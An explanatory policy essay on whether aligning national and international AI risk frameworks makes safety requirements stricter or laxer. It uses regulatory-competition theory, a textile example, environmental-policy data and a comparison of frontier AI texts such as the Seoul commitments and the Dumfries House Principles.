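# Whether aligning national AI risk frameworks raises or lowers safety requirements

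## What harmonizing safety rules means

Harmonization means changing the rules of several jurisdictions so that they are the same or share a common core. Governments have done this for decades with toys, medicines and chemicals, largely so that manufacturers can sell one product in many countries. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies are now attempting something similar with rules on AI risks, especially those on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

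Much of the pressure to harmonize comes from the complaint that a company offering one model worldwide has to satisfy the European Union, several American states and other authorities, each with its own definitions and deadlines. The OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy countries, sorts the costs of such differences into three kinds in its guide *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*: finding out what each authority requires, adapting the product, and proving conformity to each authority separately. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, asked California's governor to treat a company as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argued for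 one national standard that could become the base of a global one. Other developers also want regulation, though their proposals may differ. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

People who do not build models want to know whether the single rule will be stricter or laxer than the ones it replaces. They cannot tell from a company's support for it. When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September 2026, every item on its list was something a well-resourced lab already did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a law might change nothing at the largest companies but require a good deal of a smaller one. It would also stop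 the largest companies from quietly dropping those practices later.

### What there is to align

Rules on AI risk come in four main kinds, which differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. A binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, carries legal penalties. A voluntary code, such as the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, commits only the companies that sign it. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should assign responsibility, keep records, and have managers review its processes. A company commitment, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, is a developer's promise about its own conduct.

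Aligning two different kinds of text, such as a statute and a promise, can change their legal force even where the wording matches. A promise becomes enforceable when lawmakers copy it into a statute, while a statute loses force when it accepts a promise as proof of compliance.

### One rule, or two that count as one

Countries can harmonize rules by copying another country's rule, negotiating a joint one, or all referring to a third party's text, typically an international standard. Medical device regulators distinguish harmonization from convergence. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) defines convergence as a voluntary process in which requirements grow more similar over time. If American state laws came to "mirror one another," as Lehane hopes, that would be convergence, since each state remains free to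 set its own rules.

Minimum harmonization sets a common minimum standard that countries may exceed. Total harmonization, also called full or maximum harmonization, sets a common standard that countries may neither undercut nor exceed. These terms come from scholars. Krämer and Onida point out in *Stricter Standards* that EU law does not use them and simply allows countries, in certain fields and under certain conditions, to keep or introduce more stringent national legislation. Readers have to work out from each law's clauses which kind of harmonization it sets.

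Equivalence keeps both rules but treats them as the same because their results are close enough. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting one another's differing regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules "adequately fulfil the objectives" of their own. The importing country decides whether they do, and the word "adequately" gives it considerable discretion.

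Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results, certificates, assessors or rules. Under the broadest agreements, a country admits goods that meet the other country's rules, even where those differ from its own. The OECD describes this as rare outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Far more often, countries accept only each other's testing and certification, and each product must still meet the importing country's rules.

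Reliance requires less of the partners. A regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's work but, under the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) definition, "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for the decision. The IMDRF classes recognition as a type of reliance with minimal or no further review. Distinguishing the two terms makes clear which regulator decides.

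### A textile in two countries

This example comes from *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA's)* (2001) by TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer groups. Country A lets shops sell a textile only if it withstands at least 200 degrees Celsius before catching fire, while Country B requires only 180. The table shows the minimum fire resistance for textiles sold in each country under each arrangement, taking 190 degrees as the compromise.

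| Arrangement | Shops in A | Shops in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 |
| Upward harmonization | 200 | 200 |
| Downward harmonization | 180 | 180 |
| Compromise harmonization | 190 | 190 |
| Equivalence "within ten percent" | 200 with A's approval, 180 with B's | 180 |
| Acceptance of tests against the importer's own rule | 200, whichever country's laboratory ran the test | 180, whichever country's laboratory ran the test |

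A compromise of 190 raises the requirement in B, but its effect in A depends on whether 190 is a minimum or a fixed requirement for both countries, known as total harmonization. If it is a minimum, A can keep its 200, and neither country's written rule gets weaker. Under total harmonization, A must lower its requirement to 190, so the rule becomes stricter in B and weaker in A. Neither country could then require 210 when a better fiber came along without reopening the agreement.

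Even a common minimum can let less fire-resistant cloth into A if the agreement includes a market access clause, which forbids countries from excluding foreign products that meet that minimum. A could then require its own weavers to meet 200 degrees while its shops sold imported cloth that burns at 190. Klamert (2015), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Harmonisation*, observes that such clauses preserve the differences between national rules but cancel their practical effects.

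Under equivalence, A's rule still requires 200, but shops there can legally sell cloth that burns at 180. Whether the two rules count as equivalent also depends on which one the negotiators measure from, because B's limit is exactly ten percent below A's, but A's is eleven percent above B's. If A later raises its limit to 210, ten percent below that is 189, so B's rule no longer qualifies and A's regulator has to choose between the better standard and the trade arrangement. TACD concluded that equivalence is unsuitable for safety standards. That goes further than the example supports, since the damage comes from the loose tolerance. The paper itself reports that US Food and Drug Administration documents defined equivalence in ways ranging from "at least the same level of consumer protection", which would have kept the 180-degree cloth out, to "sufficiently comparable".

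When A accepts tests that B's laboratory runs against A's own rule, the 200-degree requirement stays the same and the weaver in B avoids a second round of testing. TACD, which is generally wary of such agreements, found this form the least objectionable. But A's consumers now depend on B's laboratory. If its oven reads ten degrees too high, cloth that burns at 190 will arrive in A with a certificate for 200. Under reliance, A's regulator would read the same laboratory report, could ask for another test, and would make the decision itself.

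OpenAI's 2025 request to California is an example of equivalence. State requirements would have stayed in force, but a company could have met them by signing the European code. That route was not obviously less demanding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by a Washington research institute, found that European rules cover a wider range of models, risks and harms than any state law now in force. The letter's other route, an agreement with a federal agency, is harder to judge. Such an agreement can demand much or little, so there is no fixed requirement to compare with the state's.

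### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

The faulty oven is a problem of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain, defines this as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers testing, inspection, auditing and certification. The vocabulary also distinguishes assessors by their interest in the result. The maker of a product performs first-party assessment, a buyer or someone else with a user's interest performs second-party assessment, and a body independent of the maker and without a user's interest performs third-party assessment. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so hiring an external firm to examine an AI model does not in itself make the assessment independent.

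Accreditation is formal confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) shows how accreditation can let countries rely on each other's testing. Each member state appoints a single non-profit accreditation body, which may not sell the same services as the laboratories and certifiers it examines. The national accreditation bodies then evaluate one another. Once a body has passed, authorities in the other member states must accept its accreditation certificates, along with the test reports and certificates that its accredited laboratories issue.

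A notified body is an organization, usually private, that a member state designates to carry out conformity assessment under EU law. A harmonized standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has officially cited the standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

### The five parts of stringency

The textile example varies only one number. Real safety rules have at least five parts that can change independently, and "raising requirements" can refer to any of them.

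Scope is the set of products, companies and harms that a rule covers. The textile rule might apply only to curtains, or to clothing as well. In AI, California's law applies only to large developers' models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while the EU's heaviest duties start at 10<sup>25</sup>. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models exceeded the higher threshold and about 18 exceeded the lower one.

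A rule's level is how strict its requirements are for whatever it covers. For example, requiring a report within one day is stricter than allowing ten. A rule with a broader scope does not necessarily have a higher level. The European code requires companies to report a broader range of AI incidents than the state laws do, but it allows ten days to report after a person's death, whereas several state bills set a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

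Precision is how little the rule leaves to interpretation. "Withstands 200 degrees for one minute over a specified burner" is more precise than "adequately fire-resistant." A fair measure is how often two competent assessors, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Precision differs from the other parts because more of it does not always make a rule stricter. A precise rule can set a low standard, and a vague one can leave a determined regulator room to ask for more. The AI Act's duties for frontier developers are broadly worded, and the code of practice is meant to supply the detail.

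Checking covers who verifies compliance, how often, and with what access. Compliance with the same 200-degree rule can be shown by a weaver's own declaration or by an independent laboratory's test. Enforcement is what follows a breach, and it can be measured by counting inspections, fines and recalls. Harmonization is less likely to equalize enforcement than any other part of a rule. The OECD calls it a misperception that common rules bring seamless enforcement. EU directives, for example, apply to every member state, but each state writes them into its own law and enforces them itself.

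One reform can widen the scope of safety rules while reducing the checking they require. Before New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, reached its final text, it was expanded to cover the risk of humans losing control over AI, but it lost a requirement that third parties evaluate models.

The textile rule shows how much harm such a trade can do. Suppose A and B harmonize upward to 200 degrees but let weavers certify their own cloth, which A used to require independent laboratories to test. Of every 1,000 rolls offered in A, say 100 burn below 200 degrees. If the laboratories caught 90 of these and self-certification catches 50, the number of dangerous rolls in A's shops rises from 10 to 50, even though the treaty harmonized the limit upward. B may still be better off, because its limit used to be lower. Whether the treaty is stricter overall depends on how much weight one gives each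 part.

### Rules on paper and harm in the world

All five parts describe rules and how authorities apply them, so they don't measure how many burns occur. If nearly all the cloth on sale in B already withstood 210 degrees, raising B's limit from 180 to 200 would change the law but hardly change the cloth. If most textile fires start from open flames far hotter than 200 degrees, the new limit might prevent few injuries even if all cloth met it. Similarly, a country that lowers an obsolete limit may do no harm.

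In AI, written rules and actual practice already differ. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an AI Safety Index, which found in 2025 that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Rules modeled on the industry's existing practice may therefore do more than confirm it. A law requiring every developer to do what the most careful company does would make some of them do more than they do now, if it were enforced.

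Harmonization can also reduce harm without making any limit stricter. Under an OECD system for the mutual acceptance of chemical test data, governments use each other's safety studies instead of ordering new ones. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €309 million a year and reports that participating countries can evaluate and manage more chemicals than they could alone. It also says that the costs and benefits of such arrangements have rarely been quantified. Measuring the effects is even harder for frontier AI. State laws define a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and such events are too rare for a yearly count to show whether a rule is working. Evidence on how harmonization affects actual harm therefore has to come mainly from older industries.

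## Why common rules settle at a high or a low level

A common rule can fall anywhere between the laxest and the strictest of the national rules it replaces. Its strictness depends largely on who can make a credible threat. Companies can threaten to move to a country with lighter rules, and countries with large markets can threaten to shut out goods that don't meet their own rules. These threats may already have made national rules stricter or laxer before negotiations begin.

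### The race to the bottom

The pessimistic theory starts from regulatory competition, in which countries adjust their rules to attract or keep business. Suppose one country makes its steelworks fit filters to their chimneys and its neighbor does not. Steel from the first country now costs more, customers switch to the neighbor's, and the steelmakers ask their government to relax the rule. If it does, the neighbor loses its advantage and has a reason to relax some rule of its own. The process stops only when no government gains by relaxing its rules further.

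Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, write that governments may feel this pressure because they want to attract foreign investors, because domestic companies are leaving, or because those companies threaten to leave. The threats probably matter more than actual departures. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, cite earlier research showing that companies rarely relocate over environmental costs, and they treat lobbying about lost competitiveness as the main channel. Governments can therefore be under pressure even when no companies leave.

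The theory that competition between countries lowers standards holds only if compliance is expensive. The political scientist David Vogel has argued that, outside a handful of industries, environmental rules have cost too little to make rich countries choose between protection and competitiveness. The theory also depends on governments listening to companies that can relocate and ignoring voters, who often want stricter rules. It fits taxes better, since they are a direct cost to companies. Holzinger and Sommerer cite several studies in which competition between states drove down tax rates on capital.

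### How strict rules spread

Vogel's best-known counterexample, from *Trading Up* (1995), is the California effect. When California tightened its emission limits for cars, it could apply them to every car sold in the state, wherever it was built. Most other American states soon followed. Licensing a car is expensive, so a manufacturer that had already designed a cleaner model for California had good reason to want the same rule elsewhere. Holzinger and Knill explain in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy* that the effect requires a single design to save companies more than the stricter standard costs them.

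The Brussels effect, described by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, goes further because no other government has to change its law. Companies adopt the European rule worldwide for their own convenience. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarizes Bradford's conditions, which are demanding. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rule must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as European consumers, because a company could escape a rule tied to its headquarters by relocating. Finally, the product must be indivisible, meaning that one version for everyone costs less than a separate version for Europe.

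Apple's switch to USB-C on iPhones fits this account. The EU required USB-C only within its own market, and Apple could have kept its Lightning connector elsewhere, but it changed the phone worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues point out that no other government cared much about Lightning. If a large country had insisted on it, Apple would have had to make two versions of the phone.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, emphasizes the role of governments rather than companies. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that the states with the largest internal markets, chiefly the United States and the EU, determine whether common rules emerge. Foreign companies need access to those markets, so smaller countries gain little by holding out. The others mostly follow when the large powers agree, but if the large powers disagree, each promotes its own standard and recruits allies. A large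 state that prefers light rules can use its market power to pull the common level down, just as California used its market power to pull it up.

### Rules on products and rules on processes

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied European integration, expected product rules to drift upward, provided that strict countries may exclude non-compliant goods, and process rules to drift downward. A product rule covers the goods themselves, such as how much carbon monoxide a car may emit, while a process rule covers how they are made, such as what a steelworks may release from its chimney. Officials can test an imported car and turn it away if it fails. But steel from a dirty plant is identical to steel from a clean one, and trade law generally gives the importing country no ground to refuse it. A country with strict process rules therefore burdens its own steelmakers but not their foreign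 competitors.

The upward drift is plausible for cars because EU and WTO rules often let a country block goods on health or environmental grounds. Where countries have promised to admit each other's products regardless, a strict country loses this leverage, and product rules come under the same downward pressure as process rules.

Holzinger and Knill conclude from this that if minimum harmonization includes a market access clause, which makes every country admit goods that meet the common minimum, a country with a higher standard handicaps only its own producers. It will be tempted to lower its standard to the minimum, which then also acts as a maximum. They cite European car emission limits before 1989, when EU law let member states deviate from the common limits. Only Germany ever set stricter ones, briefly in the 1980s, because its carmakers had a technological lead and agreed to it. But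 countries don't always give in to this pressure. Germany also kept its limits for large power plants stricter than the European directive, even though these were process rules, which are less protected from such pressure according to the theory.

### Five countries and one rule

Suppose five countries regulate the same risk with stringencies of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where each number combines the five parts of stringency. They negotiate and agree on the middle level, 6. Under total harmonization, every country moves to 6 and the average stays at 6, because the two lax countries rise by as much in total as the two strict ones fall.

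If 6 is only a floor, the lax countries still have to raise their requirements to 6. If the strict countries keep theirs, the stringencies become 6, 6, 6, 8 and 10, and the average rises to 7.2. If competition then leads the strict countries to lower their requirements to the floor, the average falls back to 6, the same as under total harmonization.

These averages count every country equally, which makes little sense for a rule on how companies develop frontier models. Lancieri and colleagues note that only a few companies have the data and chips to build large general-purpose models. A country without such a company can adopt a very strict development rule that applies to no one. Weighting each country by its share of frontier development is more informative. The shares in this table are illustrative; where one country has 80 percent, the other four have 5 percent each.

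| Where frontier development takes place | Before | Everyone at 6 | Floor of 6, strict countries hold | Floor of 6, strict countries drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in all five | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 80% in the strictest country | 9 | 6 | 9.3 | 6 |
| 80% in the laxest country | 3 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Half in the strictest, half in the laxest | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The same treaty can double the stringency a typical developer faces or cut it by a third, depending on where developers work. If most work in the laxest country, almost any agreement at 6 greatly raises the requirements they face, and it hardly matters whether the strict countries keep their stricter rules. A floor adds very little when most developers work in the strictest country, and total harmonization sharply lowers the requirements they face.

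Developers can also move between countries. In the second row, if half of the strictest country's developers leave for the laxest one and there is no agreement, the weighted average drops from 9 to 5.8, even though no government has changed its law. With a floor of 6, and if the strict countries keep their own requirements, the same move lowers the average only from 9.3 to 7.7. The best argument for a floor in a country that already has strict rules is that it limits what developers can gain by leaving.

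Timing also changes the result. Holzinger and Knill compare countries that harmonize early with countries that compete first. Suppose that competition over a process rule halves each country's distance from the laxest before talks begin. The stringencies are then 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a compromise at the average sets the common rule at 4. If competition over a product rule halves each country's distance from the strictest, the compromise is 8. On this reasoning, countries should harmonize process rules early but can wait to harmonize product rules. The advice assumes that negotiators settle at the average. Holzinger and Knill make this assumption for convenience and accept that a real negotiation could end anywhere in the range.

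### What happened to environmental rules

Environmental policy is a good test of these theories because many countries regulated the same pollutants over the same decades, with and without international agreements. Holzinger and colleagues tracked 40 environmental policies in 24 countries at four dates between 1970 and 2000. The sample included 14 western EU members, Norway, Switzerland, five eastern European countries, the United States, Mexico and Japan. Experts on each country reported whether it had a policy, which instrument it used and what limit it set. The researchers then compared all 276 pairs of countries.

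Countries found it much easier to agree that something needed a rule than to agree on the exact limit. In 1970 the average policy existed in 11 percent of the countries, and by 2000 in 78 percent. On a scale where 100 percent means identical policies, the similarity of the average pair of countries rose from 4 to 56 percent. For exact limits, it reached only 33 percent.

Growing similarity could mean that everyone became equally lax. To check, Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 numerical limits year by year until 2005 and counted 918 changes, of which 865 tightened a limit or introduced one. When regrouped here by type of rule, their counts go against the prediction for process rules.

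| Type of rule | Changes | Tightened or introduced | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: fuels, cars, lorries | 569 | 550 | 19 |
| Processes with a common EU limit: large combustion plants | 120 | 119 | 1 |
| Processes without one: industrial wastewater | 133 | 110 | 23 |
| Little affected by trade: motorway noise, recycling targets | 96 | 86 | 10 |

These figures count a brand-new limit as a tightening, which overstates the trend, but not by enough to change the conclusion. *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?*, a German-language paper also by Holzinger and Sommerer, lists how many countries had each limit at each date. Judging by those counts, a little over 300 of the 865 appear to have been first-time limits. Without them, tightenings would still outnumber loosenings by about ten to one. Sixteen of the loosenings also came from a change in how Europe measures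 nitrogen oxides from cars, which raised the numerical limit without relaxing the requirement.

Many of the changes were large. Between 1980 and 2005, the average limit on carbon monoxide from cars fell from 29.7 to 2.5 grams per kilometer, and the average limit on lead in petrol fell from 0.38 to 0.01 grams per liter. Limits on industrial processes changed less. The average limit on sulfur dioxide from large combustion plants fell from 582 to 386 milligrams per cubic meter between 1990 and 2005, while the number of countries with a limit rose from 11 to 21.

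Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, expected process rules to weaken but concluded that the data contradicted this. Their conclusion holds in general, but wastewater is a partial exception. The average limits for lead, copper, zinc and chromium in wastewater were all looser in 2005 than in 1980, with copper rising from 0.83 to 1.25 milligrams per liter. Much of this loosening happened because more countries adopted limits, and the new limits tended to be laxer. Only 7 countries had a copper limit in 1980, compared with 17 in 2005. A country that goes from no limit to a lax one has still become stricter. Even so, it is suggestive that the looser averages appeared in process rules that the EU had not harmonized.

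A binding international rule did not guarantee a stricter average either. The average limit on coliform bacteria in bathing water loosened in every decade, from 4,420 in 1980 to 7,556 in 2000, even though international rules covered it throughout.

### Harmonization or competition

The researchers also tried to separate the causes. In the 2008 study, pairs of EU countries became more alike by about three extra percentage points per decade, after allowing for income, culture and other factors. Joining the same international bodies also made countries' policies more similar, and so did long membership in them, apparently because officials learned from one another. Trade volume between two countries had no clear effect. These results explain why rules became similar, but not why they became strict.

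In Holzinger and Sommerer's regressions on the 17 limits, which are more relevant to the question, EU members tightened their limits about 1.4 times as often as comparable non-members. Trade and foreign investment again had no clear effect. For process rules alone, EU membership made no clear difference, probably because most of those rules had no common European limit. Joining international environmental agreements, however, was associated with more tightening of these rules.

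The summary of the German-language paper reports no effect of economic competition, yet in its model for the years after 1990, countries that depended more on trade tightened their rules less often. The estimate implies roughly a quarter fewer tightenings when trade rises from 50 to 90 percent of national income. Holzinger and Sommerer rightly add that tightening less often is not the same as loosening, so the result suggests that competition slowed the move to stricter rules but did not cause anything like a race to the bottom.

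The EU often acted on a trend that was already under way, so these studies don't prove that harmonization raised standards. In the five years before the EU adopted a common sulfur dioxide limit for combustion plants in 1988, the number of countries in the sample with their own limit rose from 9 to 14. Holzinger and Sommerer propose that governments and companies were in a "race to Brussels", seeking a common rule because, like a cartel, it would spare them from undercutting one another. If so, competition looks harmless in the data partly because harmonization stopped it in time. The data can't show whether process rules would have weakened without harmonization.

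The larger limitation is that all of these studies measure laws rather than pollution. Several eastern European countries adopted extremely strict limits on water pollution for the sake of their reputation but did not apply them. When they replaced these with realistic limits in the 1990s, this counted as a loosening in the data, though the rivers may have become cleaner. It is just as possible for the data to miss a real loosening. Holzinger and colleagues warn in the 2008 study that a race to the bottom may persist in enforcement, because a government can keep a strict law while quietly going easy on its industry.

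Environmental policy also started from almost nothing in 1970, so standards had far more room to rise than to fall. AI law is at a similar stage now. If countries adopt many new and stricter AI rules over the next decade, that would therefore be weak evidence that aligning the rules helped.

### Whether AI rules cover a product or a process

AI rules fall on both sides of Scharpf's line between product and process rules. Selling access to a model resembles selling a car. A government can forbid the sale until the developer meets its requirements, and the developer wants the customers. Training a model resembles making steel, because a buyer cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how well the developer guarded the model against theft or what tests it ran during training. Internal use, where a company uses a new model for its own research before releasing it, is even further from the product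 side because nothing crosses a border where a foreign government could stop it.

Scharpf's argument implies upward pressure on rules for released models and downward pressure on rules for training and internal use. The downward pressure is worrying because a model can be stolen, or humans can lose control of it, before it is ever sold.

Governments can partly solve the problem by turning a process rule into a condition of sale. A country could admit a model only if the developer documents how it trained, tested and secured the model. Lancieri and colleagues describe similar extensions of national law in other fields. American and European competition authorities prosecute price-fixing agreements made abroad if they raise prices at home, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant even when they store it overseas. But a condition of sale only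 works on developers that want to sell in that country, and a foreign regulator will find it harder to verify what happened inside a laboratory than to test a car.

Bradford's indivisibility condition is more likely to hold for rules about how an underlying AI model is trained than for rules about how a chatbot answers. Developers can adapt a finished general-purpose model fairly cheaply through fine-tuning, a round of further training on specialized data, but training the underlying model takes enormous amounts of data and computing. A European rule about a chatbot's answers might therefore change only the European version. If a large market made a requirement on the underlying training a condition of sale, it would be much more likely to benefit users everywhere, because few companies would pay to train twice. So the AI rules that spread most easily may be process rules that a government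 enforces at the point of sale.

Even then, other governments may not go along. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that there will be a Brussels effect for AI, because countries think too much is at stake to let a foreign jurisdiction set the rules. They expect a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation. In their view, iPhone charging ports followed the EU's standard because no other government objected, whereas several powerful governments do object to the EU setting the rules for AI.

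### Whether developers would move

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in the jurisdiction with the most convenient rules while still serving customers elsewhere. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may shift development to countries with fewer restrictions, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. The article gives no cases or data to show that this is happening.

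Lancieri and colleagues cite Google Books as a precedent. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad exception for fair use. Europeans could use the service, but the copying that might have broken European law took place elsewhere, and Google avoided liability in Europe. Training an AI model on copyrighted text in a permissive country and then offering it worldwide follows the same pattern. Host countries may also encourage such moves. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives.

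But according to the same paper, evasion is fairly rare, even among companies whose products are purely data. Companies know that a government with a large market can make relocating pointless by extending its law to activities abroad. Physical assets also make it harder to move. Frontier training depends on large data centers, although a developer may be able to rent computing power in another country without moving its staff. Strict rules can even attract business. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) argues that clear regulation can give companies legal certainty and make customers more willing to adopt AI, so competition between regulators could raise requirements as well as lower them.

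Whether common rules settle at a high or a low level depends a good deal on what compliance costs. Vogel's case against the race to the bottom rested on environmental rules being cheap relative to companies' other expenses. Paperwork and testing may well be cheap for a frontier developer too. A rule that delayed a release by several months while competitors went ahead would be a greater burden, and the environmental studies offer little guidance on burdens of that kind.

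For now, the pressure seems to come more from the threat of falling behind than from companies leaving. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies invoked the innovation race when they urged California's governor to veto a 2024 AI safety bill, and European companies used similar arguments to soften the AI Act. Counting relocated laboratories would miss this kind of lobbying, which the environmental literature also describes.

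A floor agreed among competing countries would weaken that argument, but only if it included the countries where the developers are. In the last row of the weighted example, development is split between the strictest and the laxest country. The other three could all raise their training rules to 10 and the weighted average would stay at 6. If only the laxest country changed its rules, from 2 to 6, the average would rise to 8.

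## Why international agreements on AI tend to be vague

An agreement that covers the countries where developers work needs those countries' consent. Negotiators can win it by weakening the common rule, or by wording the rule so loosely that every government can read it as describing what it already does. With loose wording, the texts converge but each country's requirements stay the same.

### How negotiators settle on vague words

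Most international agreements need every party's consent. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal argued that if all the important parties must agree, and they judge each measure only on its own merits, they will adopt nothing stronger than the least enthusiastic party accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious program. Negotiators can escape it by trading across issues, for example by offering a reluctant country money or market access in return for a stricter rule.

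In the earlier example, five countries with stringencies of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 settled on the middle value. Suppose the numbers now stand for the strictest common rule each country would accept. If all five have a veto, the rule is 2. It can rise to 4 without the most reluctant country, and to 6 without the two most reluctant. Wide membership therefore trades off against depth, meaning how far an agreement moves its members from what they would have done anyway. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) found that starting with a few keen countries and admitting others later can produce deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at once.

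That strategy would leave out most AI development if the countries that want strict rules have few developers. If the laxest of five countries had 80 percent of frontier development and the others had 5 percent each, an agreement among the three strictest could set requirements at level 6 but would cover only 15 percent of development. An agreement among all five would cover all of it, but at level 2.

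Vague wording seems to let countries avoid this choice. If one country wants a limit of 200 degrees for textiles and another wants 180, they cannot both get their way on a number. But both can sign a promise that cloth will be "adequately fire-resistant" and keep enforcing their existing limits. The words "severe", "appropriate" and "sufficient" have the same effect in texts on AI.

Governments sometimes have reasons other than evasion for keeping AI agreements vague. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) point out that loose agreements are quicker to negotiate, let governments keep more of their independence, and leave room to learn when nobody yet knows what effect a rule will have. The last reason matters a lot in AI, where a government that had written the best tests of 2023 into a treaty would want to replace them by now.

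### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists often describe how hard an agreement is using three scales from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). Obligation is how firmly the agreement binds its parties, ranging from a statement that expressly creates no legal duty to a treaty. Precision has the same meaning as in the five parts of stringency. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to an outside body, such as a court or inspectorate, to interpret the rule and settle disputes about it.

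Obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. A treaty obliging countries to sell only "adequately" fire-resistant cloth would score high on obligation and low on precision, while a weavers' pledge to make cloth that resists 200 degrees would be precise but only weakly binding. Neither involves delegation unless an outside laboratory or court makes the final decision. These scales don't measure how strict a requirement is, so a binding, exact and court-enforced rule that cloth resist 50 degrees would count as very hard law even though it would protect nobody.

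### One demand in five texts

Many recent texts on frontier AI call in some form for developers to assess severe risks before they release a model. The table shows how much five of these texts leave unspecified.

| Text | Who must act | Threshold | Test | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Developers of the most advanced systems | "Unreasonable risks", undefined | A mix of methods | Internal and independent external testers | None |
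| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | Each company sets its own | Each company chooses | Outside evaluators, "as appropriate" | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any organization that adopts it | The organization's own risk criteria | The organization's own process | A private certifier, if the organization wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| September 2026 statement | Companies | None | None named | "Qualified evaluators" | None |
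| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Nobody in particular | None | None | Nobody | None |

The Group of Seven published the Hiroshima code as voluntary guidance. The code is fairly specific about which risks developers should examine, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. It lists red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as one way to examine them. But it doesn't define how much risk is unreasonable, so two developers could get the same alarming test result and disagree about whether the risk is unreasonable. It also lets each jurisdiction implement the code's actions in its own way.

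The Seoul commitments are the most demanding on paper. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The last promise is unusually strong, but each company sets its own thresholds, and one that sets them high enough can keep the promise without ever changing a release. Outside checking is also optional, since companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

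The September statement is shorter and sounds tougher. It calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders who signed it ask companies to put the testing in their own safety protocols. They did not commit to passing a law, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. They also want states to convene "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not name a capability or a threshold.

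Twenty countries and the European Commission had signed the call by September 21, and another country signed the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict. Without the two countries that host most frontier developers, the group could agree on firmer wording, but it was largely addressing other countries' companies.

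The Dumfries House Principles are worded vaguely. King Charles III invited AI leaders to a Scottish estate in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text with participants in talks that *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes as confidential. The principle closest to requiring risk assessment reads, in full, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Another calls for AI to be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". None of the ten headings mentions a test or a release.

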